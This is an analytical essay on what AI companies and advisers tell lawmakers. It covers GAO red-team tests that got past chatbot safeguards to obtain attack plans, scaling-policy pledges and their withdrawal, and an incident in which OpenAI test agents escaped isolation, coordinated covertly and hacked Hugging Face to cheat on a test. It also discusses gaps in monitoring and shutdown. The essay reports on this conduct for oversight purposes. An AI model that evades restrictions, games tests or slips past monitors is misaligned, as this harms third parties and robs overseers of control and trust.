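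The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had long run covert tests on federal agencies at Congress's request, and its *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a special team that GAO set up in 2005 for this work. Such tests can expose expensive measures that don't work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, John Roth, then the inspector general for homeland security, warned Congress that tests of certain systems had shown no improvement after 115 audits in eleven years and billions of dollars of spending on aviation security. Leaked results from covert tests at airports led to reforms and retraining.

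Senator Maggie Hassan requested the chatbot tests as the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, according to MeriTalk (2026). She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. The investigators ran their tests in spring 2026 without telling the developers. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November.

The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most widely used platforms. They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to kill many people with a homemade bomb, and two to one in which an attacker wanted to cause economic damage by attacking the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four provided information that could help someone carry out an attack, including specific targets and methods. Safeguards activated on every platform, but the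 investigators got past them every time, needing less than 12 hours with each platform.

The investigators then checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged them largely viable, though they found mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one plan relied on an event that was not taking place on the proposed date. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an AP report, adds that one response put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls. For safety, the investigators did not test every instruction, and they did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

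Four tests can show that safeguards sometimes fail, since one failure is enough to prove that. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that they can't show how often safeguards fail or which company's are best. But the investigators are unlikely to have found the only way past the safeguards at each of the four companies.

It is less clear how much the chatbots helped. The GAO said the information wasn't new, but the chatbots had turned it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Anthropic objected that nobody had compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. The GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful, but measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The GAO therefore had little basis for saying "weeks or months". The investigators had also put the plans together themselves, partly from outside sources and their own experience.

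Hassan went further than the GAO had. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes her as saying that a terrorist could log on and have "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. The investigators did it in that time, but a terrorist without their experience might take longer or fail. An overseer can exaggerate a danger, just as a company can play one down, but the GAO had published the limits of its tests, so the companies and reporters could check Hassan's claim against them.

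### What the companies answered

All four companies had released newer models since the tests and said they had improved their products. The GAO tested the consumer versions available in the spring, which *A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

Anthropic conceded the most. It did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it designs safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail. It also said it could not verify the GAO's findings because the GAO had withheld its prompts. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic's request for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

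Google said it took the work very seriously, and pointed to its pre-release checks and its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities. The policy may give Google grounds to close an account, but it won't deter someone planning a bombing.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it applies different moderation to different accounts, and that the paid American accounts the GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. The results may therefore not hold for other users, though an attacker could also pay for a subscription. The company also said it had improved every layer of its technology, including the model's ability to recognise harmful requests when users hide their purpose.

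OpenAI welcomed the GAO's work but asked the agency to clarify which details in the plans had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. The request was reasonable, because a chatbot that fills in one gap for an expert is less dangerous than one that writes the whole plan. The GAO referred OpenAI to the description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had provided usable information.

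OpenAI also sent the investigators' old requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company verified this. Even if OpenAI is right, the exercise shows only that Astra resists requests written to defeat an older model. Investigators testing Astra would have changed their requests when it refused.

OpenAI's figures show how a safeguard can score well and still fail. The company reviewed 325 of the responses and said three fell short of its policies, so by its count more than 99 percent were acceptable. OpenAI did not use that figure as a defence. A witness who did would be telling the truth, but a legislator might well conclude that an attacker had almost no chance of getting past the safeguard.

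Attackers can keep trying, however. If each request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 requests has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. At 0.1 percent per request, the chance is still 26 percent. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably do better, but a company that noticed the attempts early could cut off access. One company did suspend an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

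Kevin Walsh of the GAO described a similar conversation with one of the companies, which he didn't name. The investigators had sent it more than 300 prompts. Its representatives said that a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and the rest had been steered towards something less harmful. Walsh thought this almost showed off the safeguards, but the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

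### When "we red-team our models" misleads

After the GAO published its report, an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News, in a statement quoted by Tom's Guide, that the company "rigorously" tests its safeguards internally and with outside experts. The GAO's results don't refute this, because the investigators had tested older models, and because a company can test rigorously and still miss a fault or find one it can't fully repair.

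But OpenAI could presumably have said the same thing, just as truthfully, in the spring, when investigators were getting past ChatGPT's safeguards. If a company would make a statement whether or not its safeguards worked, the statement can't help a legislator decide whether they do. The spokesperson also said, more informatively, that the study's findings were concerning and that it had tested an old version.

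Developers generally understand how much testing can miss. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that they recognise their models may remain vulnerable to attack even though they keep monitoring them after release. A legislator may not know this, and if he asks whether someone could use a chatbot to plan an attack and is told "We red-team our models", he will naturally take that as some kind of no.

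The expert has told him about an activity when he asked about a result. Her answer misleads him if she knows that testers got past the safeguards and the company hasn't fixed the fault, if she knows that testers never looked at the danger he asked about, or if they tested a different version from the one on sale and she has reason to think the difference matters. The same words would be harmless if his committee were only compiling a list of companies that do such testing.

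An honest answer needs to include the result and what the company did about it. With invented figures, the expert might say:

"Twelve people, five of them from outside the company, spent six weeks trying to get attack plans out of the version we now sell. They succeeded at nine of the forty tasks we set them. After we strengthened the safeguards, they tried the same forty again and succeeded at two. They'd probably do better on tasks we hadn't prepared for. We released the model anyway, because we think our monitoring would catch most people who got that far, but we haven't tested that. Someone skilled and patient can probably still get through. Your staff can read the full report in private, and I'd ask you to keep the methods out of the public record."

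She could say this in about a minute without giving an attacker anything useful. The legislator might ask why the company released a model with two known faults, or why nobody tested the monitoring. If her company never kept such figures, she can tell him so: "We paid people to attack the model, but we didn't record how often they succeeded."

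## Scaling policies and what safety advocates told lawmakers

A legislator can learn from a red-teaming report how one model did on one set of tests, but may also want to know what the developer will do if the next model does worse. In 2023, AI companies began adopting responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states in advance which test results would make it stop or add safeguards. A non-expert can hold a developer to such a policy if their advisers describe it honestly and the developer keeps its word, but both conditions have been in dispute.

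### A promise to stop

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies when it was called ARC Evals. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer should state which findings would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it relies on until then, and which tests would give early warning. It should also say whether it is prepared to pause if its protections can't keep up, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its promises.

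Suppose tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and prevent theft of the model. If it couldn't block that help, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as well as it could and build no more models like it until the developer's security improved.

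People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a scaling policy, because it stops development only when tests find a danger. METR added the condition that the tests must be accurate enough.

In the original September 2023 version of its page on scaling policies, ARC Evals called them "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry. Some readers feared that the phrase would make the policies look like a good substitute for regulation, or for a global pause if one were achievable. On 26 October, ARC Evals removed the phrase and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

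The edit also weakened a claim about what adopting a policy signals. The original said that adoption should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when it is too dangerous to continue and will react appropriately. The new version says that it should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer is to do so. A legislator who read only the original could have come away much too confident.

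### Whether silence is lying

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour attacked the policies' supporters in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They reported that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop. These people considered a halt politically impossible, so they endorsed milder measures and avoided saying anything that might sound extreme. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They said that because of this silence, people kept telling them that most of the field disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to continue developing AI.

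They did not say how many people had told them this, but they named Paul Christiano, who had contributed many of the ideas behind scaling policies, as the "loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often says the risk would be lower if everyone built AI later and more slowly.

The reply that readers of the essay liked best compared the policies' supporters to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. She is being dishonest only if she hides her preference for $20 when she discusses the subject elsewhere. The comparison is right about endorsements, because a legislator knows that campaigners ask for what they think they can get. He therefore learns little from "I support this bill" about what else they would like.

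It is different if she tells him that a family can live on $15 an hour when she doesn't believe it. An adviser who wants a halt can likewise be honest and say, "These policies are worth having, though I'd prefer to stop." If she only calls them the pragmatic middle ground, she comes close to softening her view, because the phrase makes it sound like an extreme that a lawmaker can ignore. One defender of ARC Evals argued that calling something pragmatic doesn't mean that nothing better exists, but conceded that ARC Evals should have said its conclusion wasn't obvious.

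Some supporters of scaling policies may not have been hiding their views. *RSPs are pauses done right* defended the policies as pauses with stated conditions and welcomed people who pushed for stronger measures. Leahy and Alfour wrote that many people in the field saw more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die unless progress stopped. A commenter who knew several of the groups they criticised replied that many of these people thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent. Someone who believes that can recommend a scaling policy without understating the risk they see.

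Expressing uncertainty can also be a way to avoid a question. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how great a risk human-level AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know and that the question was very difficult, then recommended testing, audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this answer looked intentionally obscure, since the senator had already raised the subject of catastrophe. He made the criticism in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington.

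Matheny's "I don't know" may have been true, and nobody has shown what he privately believed. A witness who has a rough estimate could say, "Somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, and I could easily be wrong." In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, ranges reduced trust in speakers less than vague words did.

Another defence is that nobody has to volunteer every belief. A commenter who takes iron supplements once a week pointed out that not mentioning this gives people a false belief but is hardly a lie. Habryka's partner in the dialogue usually didn't mind people keeping things private if they answered direct questions honestly.

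The supplements, however, don't affect anyone's decision. If an adviser recommends a safeguard that she thinks is far too weak, her doubt could change the legislator's vote. Lord Bridge proposed the same rule about direct questions for doctors in *Sidaway*, and it fails in the same way here. A legislator who has never heard that some specialists want a halt won't ask his adviser whether she is one of them.

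An advocate still owes a legislator less than a developer does. The developer may be the only one that has measured how often its monitor fails, whereas a legislator can get opinions about AI policy from many people. This protects him only if enough of them give their opinions. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists want a halt but only one in ten of them will say so, while the other 40 all speak freely. The legislator hears six people in favour of a halt and 40 against, so he thinks 13 percent of specialists want one, not 60 percent. Each specialist who stayed quiet misled him only slightly, but together they gave him a badly wrong picture of expert opinion.

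An adviser's choice of emphasis can have a similar effect. Habryka's partner admitted that she was often tempted to mention human extinction only briefly and then talk about terrorists and cyberattacks, which were real worries and much easier to explain. She also described a "missing mood" in the usual talk of immense potential and immense risks, because people who talk this way don't sound as if they think everyone might die. She wouldn't call this lying, but it is softening if the speaker knows that the legislator will judge the danger by how calm the speaker seems. A general practice of seeming calmer than one feels would also fail the publicity test, because lawmakers who knew about it would stop finding the calm reassuring.

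Critics also questioned Leahy and Alfour's own record. According to Habryka, Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI because they made diplomacy with the company harder. Habryka's partner had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. If Habryka is right, Alfour himself once put diplomacy ahead of candour, but that doesn't make the essay's argument wrong.

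### What happened when advocates spoke plainly

Advocates who hold back usually fear that lawmakers will stop listening to them. There is little good evidence either way. Habryka's partner had heard secondhand that one congressional office took someone less seriously after that person raised the risk of extinction, and other congressional staff had told her that the subject would be poorly received.

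*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), by Akash and hath, gives a more encouraging account. Akash had between 50 and 70 meetings with staff in May and June 2023. He found that Congress had no settled views on AI, and that many people there wanted to learn and would discuss a very wide range of ideas. He warned that this might not last if the subject became partisan. A reader cautioned that offices hire many of their staff for their skill at pretending to listen. Akash's impressions of polite meetings are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

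ControlAI, a campaign group, says it has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about the danger of human extinction from AI, and that 112 lawmakers support its campaign. If all 112 attended a briefing, then up to three quarters of those briefed support the campaign, which would be hard to explain if talk of extinction always made politicians stop listening.

But these are the group's own figures. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more interested than those who decline, and they risk little by lending their names to a campaign. The figures also don't show how many would have supported a milder message. Campaigners could find out by randomly choosing which offices hear their full concerns and which hear only about a modest bill, then comparing how the members vote.

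Alfour (2026), who came up with ControlAI's briefing plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have never heard of the danger and that policy groups worry too much about seeming respectable. An adviser who briefs European ministers' staff and senior officials gave a similar account in an online discussion. He estimated that about 2 percent of the policymakers he deals with know enough to have an opinion, another 10 percent have heard mostly dismissals, and the remaining 88 percent have never discussed the subject. He concluded that the number of people doing the briefing matters more than framing.

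These percentages are one man's impression of the people he meets. If they are roughly right, they weaken the claim that lawmakers have heard the argument and rejected it. But candour isn't a secondary matter, because an adviser who gets a meeting and talks only about cyberattacks leaves the legislator among the 88 percent.

### "Please shut up"

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were warning about catastrophe, but many politicians were unreceptive. President Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* reports that Representative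 Ted Lieu answered that members don't need a computing degree to require companies to be able to switch off a system that goes rogue. Johnson's position makes candour more important, because a legislature that leaves the rules to developers has little information except what they tell it.

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported on 24 October that lawmakers and White House advisers were tired of AI leaders and wished they would "shut up and just build their products ... safely". Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Others disliked that executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

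The same officials also complained of hearing too little, which complicates what looks like good evidence that plain speaking backfires. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a post about them the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the administration's new AI task force on a process for reporting incidents.

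A company may reasonably want to finish a review before it describes what went wrong. But if Amodei already knew about the incidents, he could have said that something had happened and that the company was still looking into it. Officials could then have asked about their own websites, whereas they can do little with a general warning that AI might kill everyone. They objected to hearing often about that distant danger while learning late about the incidents, which is compatible with wanting honest briefings.

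The people they were tired of were also chief executives with products to sell and, in some cases, companies to take public. Representative Ro Khanna told Curi that nobody can trust billionaires to make decisions that keep people safe. An independent specialist who raises the same fears in a private meeting might do better. Politics had also changed since Akash's meetings, as he had said it might.

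### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic adopted the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, promising to make its safeguards stricter as its models became more capable and to stop if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to stop. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause or delay new models, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

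In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had done some good. It had pushed the company to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and governments had begun to require developers to publish them.

Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

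Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

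Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably think they are. A promise to stop that lasts only until stopping becomes expensive also gives overseers little protection when they most need it.

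Anthropic has replaced the pledge by publishing its own plans and, separately, the safeguards that it thinks the whole industry needs but says it can't commit to alone. It publicly grades itself on a list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models, including any gap between its safeguards and its advice to the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this.

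*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He also complained that the company had earlier changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

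Anthropic says it considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily comply with its pledge, and decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It would also have been worse for overseers than withdrawing the pledge openly, as Anthropic did, because they would have kept relying on a promise that no longer restricted anything. The open withdrawal let them see that they needed something else to rely on.

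The announcement could have been plainer. It gives the reasons at length and mentions restructuring the policy and "more realistic" commitments, but it never uses the word "pause". A busy legislator could read it and think that Anthropic had made only administrative changes. Anthropic's public list of versions includes marked-up copies showing the changes in 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 3.0, perhaps because Anthropic had rewritten too much for one to be readable. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so an overseer who learned it in February would have had four more revisions to check in less than five months.

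### Google's late report

Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. Critics found that report thin, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking commitments to openness it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept them.

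Google answered that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. It had said earlier that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

The three-week delay was short, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. Google's explanation for it is more worrying. A lawmaker who hears that a company reports on the safety of the models it releases will assume that a model has been released once anyone can use it. If the company privately means something narrower, it has promised less than he thinks, and he will find out only when he asks for a report and there isn't one. The parliamentarians sensibly asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public had access to it.

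Anthropic's change was far larger, but it was easier for an overseer to respond to, because the company admitted that it had changed something.

### What a developer owes after changing a promise

A voluntary promise can affect how a legislator votes. Suppose he is deciding whether the law should require developers to stop when their safeguards fall behind. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one company's safeguards will fall behind in the next two years. He expects a company that has pledged to stop to do so nine times in ten, and one that hasn't to do so half the time. The chance that the company carries on without adequate safeguards is therefore 1 percent with the pledge and 5 percent without it. He might vote for the requirement at 5 percent but not at 1 percent, even though the company's models are the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why the withdrawal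 of a pledge is material information.

A developer that drops a safety promise owes notice to the lawmakers it briefed on that promise, preferably before the change takes effect, while they can still act on it. A post on the company's website isn't enough if its staff described the old promise to them in person. The staff know which offices they briefed and can write to each of them: "We told you that we would stop if our safeguards fell behind. We no longer promise that."

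It should also revisit any argument that depended on the promise. When Amodei opposed prescriptive rules in 2024, he said the science of testing AI was immature. Two years later, Anthropic gave the same immaturity as one reason its own fixed thresholds had not worked as it hoped. Both statements may be correct. But legislators who accepted the first because companies had made their own commitments now have reason to reconsider, and a company that welcomed their trust in 2024 should tell them so.

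A developer should keep its promise in some cases, especially when only the cost of doing so has changed. But keeping a safeguard that turns out not to work benefits nobody, and a company that could never revise its policy would probably write a vague one. If overseers punish open withdrawals as severely as hidden ones, developers will learn to hide their withdrawals. Overseers can reasonably accept that voluntary promises will change and still put the essential ones into law.

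Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anyone who described the pledge to a lawmaker at the time needed to mention that too, because a lawmaker who heard only that Anthropic would stop got a more reassuring account than the company itself believed.

In 2023, METR had anticipated the problem of competitors. It suggested that a developer might write an exception into its policy, allowing it to continue if others were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A developer that used the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the government explicitly that its work was no longer safe. This is much harder for a company than explaining a policy change, because officials who hear it will want to know why they shouldn't shut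 the company down.

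## What OpenAI told Congress after its agents attacked Hugging Face

In August 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress had reason to ask whether OpenAI could stop its systems if they became dangerous. OpenAI told them that it was building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, but it didn't send the records they had asked for.

The attack happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. OpenAI ran the models as agents, programs that work through long tasks with little supervision. It meant to keep most of them apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on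 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

### Twenty-three questions

On 10 August, Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI with Doris Matsui and 27 other members of the House (Casar, 2026). They asked the company to publish the detailed logs of what the agents had done and to answer 23 questions by 24 August. Many of the questions needed no technical knowledge, such as how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had warned the company, and when it could have stopped the attack.

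OpenAI had already promised in July to publish a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The promise came from a spokesperson, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying that OpenAI was still investigating. The 37-page report appeared on 26 August. In an accompanying summary, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

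OpenAI's letter to the members is dated 31 August, a week after their deadline, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, dates it 2 September, the day Casar answered it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". It also said it would watch its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. For much of the rest, it referred the members to already public reports and a conference talk. It did not include the logs, and neither Reuters nor Casar mentions OpenAI giving a reason.

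Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and listed what was still missing. He wrote that OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. It also had not said whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack, or how it had classified the models under its own safety framework. A legislator can understand the answers to these questions without reading the logs. If OpenAI had no reliable count of earlier escapes, it could have said so, but it must have known whether it had contacted law enforcement.

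Casar also wanted OpenAI to commit to safeguards that would guarantee no such attack happens again. No developer could honestly promise that, so an overseer who insists on it is asking for false reassurance. Casar is also not a neutral reader of the company's answers, since he will sponsor a House bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator sets safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an AP report.

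Casar had sent a similar letter to Anthropic about three incidents during tests of its models. Anthropic replied on 24 August, also without providing logs. It said the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents", and Casar (2026) answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but according to Casar it had not fully explained which models, kinds of test and period these covered, or whether it could now say that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic had started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic did agree to an independent review by METR.

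### A shutdown procedure still to come

A few days before it wrote to the members of Congress, OpenAI had called fully automatic shutdown an "end goal". At the time of the letter, its system relied on staff responding to alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or test. OpenAI later described this as the rule for the most severe alerts.

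An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after a monitor detected it. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, because the break-in at Hugging Face came almost three days after the first message on the main board.

Alerting staff had already failed once, however. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The new rule is better because it makes staff pause the test unless they can show that nothing is wrong. But the same staff, who may be under pressure to finish the test, still decide what counts as a false alarm.

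The difference between a planned shutdown procedure and a working one mattered to Congress because a bill on shutdown was pending when OpenAI's letter arrived. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (2026). OpenAI's plan to build automated shutdown only shows that it takes the problem seriously, and does nothing to reduce this year's risk. A member who heard about the plan might still reasonably conclude that the companies had the problem under control. A legislator would therefore need to know when the procedure will be ready, which systems it will cover and who can override it.

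The word "shutdown" also draws attention to the part of the problem that OpenAI had more or less solved. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and it began doing so on 19 July, once it had noticed what they were doing. It had failed to notice in time, or to act when it did notice. An automatic shutdown switch works only if a monitor triggers it. Before the attack, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but those monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. If a legislator had asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its agents, an expert could truthfully have answered that it monitored most of its coding agents. The legislator would have been reassured without learning that the tests were not monitored.

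Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors cover 90 percent of a developer's test runs and catch 80 percent of the serious misbehaviour in them. If serious misbehaviour is equally common in all the runs, even a shutdown procedure that never fails would stop only 72 percent of it. The figure could be much lower if the unmonitored runs are the ones in which the developer has told its agents to hack something.

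OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they ought to do well on this incident. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

It could have told the members something like this:

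"We can't yet shut agents down automatically, and we don't know when we'll be able to. A monitor alerts our staff, who have to pause the work if they can't rule the alert out within 30 minutes. In June our staff saw an alert and let the test go on. We've since changed the rule, but nobody outside the company has tested the new one."

### Who could read the logs

Legislators could hardly have read the logs themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years. Legislators would also not have understood much of the text, because the agents wrote to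 one another in a compressed shorthand that even the investigators found hard to follow.

Publishing the logs, as Casar had asked, might have taught attackers how the agents broke in and exposed the passwords and access keys the agents had collected from other people. It might also have revealed details of its models that OpenAI treats as trade secrets. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't rule out showing the logs to someone Casar trusts. A patient who can't read her own scan can still take it to another doctor, and if the hospital withheld it on the grounds that she wouldn't understand it, she would rightly suspect another reason.

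Others had asked for narrower kinds of access. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on 31 July. A briefing is quick, but the company chooses what to show. In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie describes a coalition that wanted the government to investigate with help from independent auditors. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Auditors or agency staff could look for things that OpenAI hadn't thought to mention or preferred not to, and then tell Congress in plain words what they found.

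### Investigators whom OpenAI invited

OpenAI could reply that outside experts had already seen the records. It had invited an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and talked in some depth with nine of its staff. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

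OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this left gaps, which a senator given the same transcripts would not have known, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They then took 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

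But OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not look into the message boards that agents had used since May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. They also could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using that model too.

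The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies from the investigation. OpenAI therefore referred Casar to investigators who had not examined the alerts or the shutdown plan. Even if their findings about how the agents behaved are excellent, they give a legislator no reason to believe that the alerts will work.

Casar complained about "hand-picked investigators". OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the broad terms of the investigation, and it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although a private version had more than 100. But the investigators published these conditions and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is close to what Thompson meant by second-order publicity. Readers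 can't see the missing passages, but they know who removed them and are told by someone who has read them whether they matter. Overseers could ask for such a statement whenever a developer edits an outside report, though it doesn't help with questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask.

The researchers also acknowledged that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader said the report was not independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than the company's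 account alone. They can both be right, since an overseer can learn a lot from invited investigators and still need some whom the company didn't invite.

The researchers had too much text to read in the time available, so they had to leave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. An overseer who relies on the report is therefore relying partly on one of the models under investigation.

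An investigator appointed by Congress could choose the dates and questions, compare how several companies' models read the material, and report to a committee before OpenAI made any edits. OpenAI could still ask the committee to keep passwords and trade secrets out of the public version.

### The Senate inquiries

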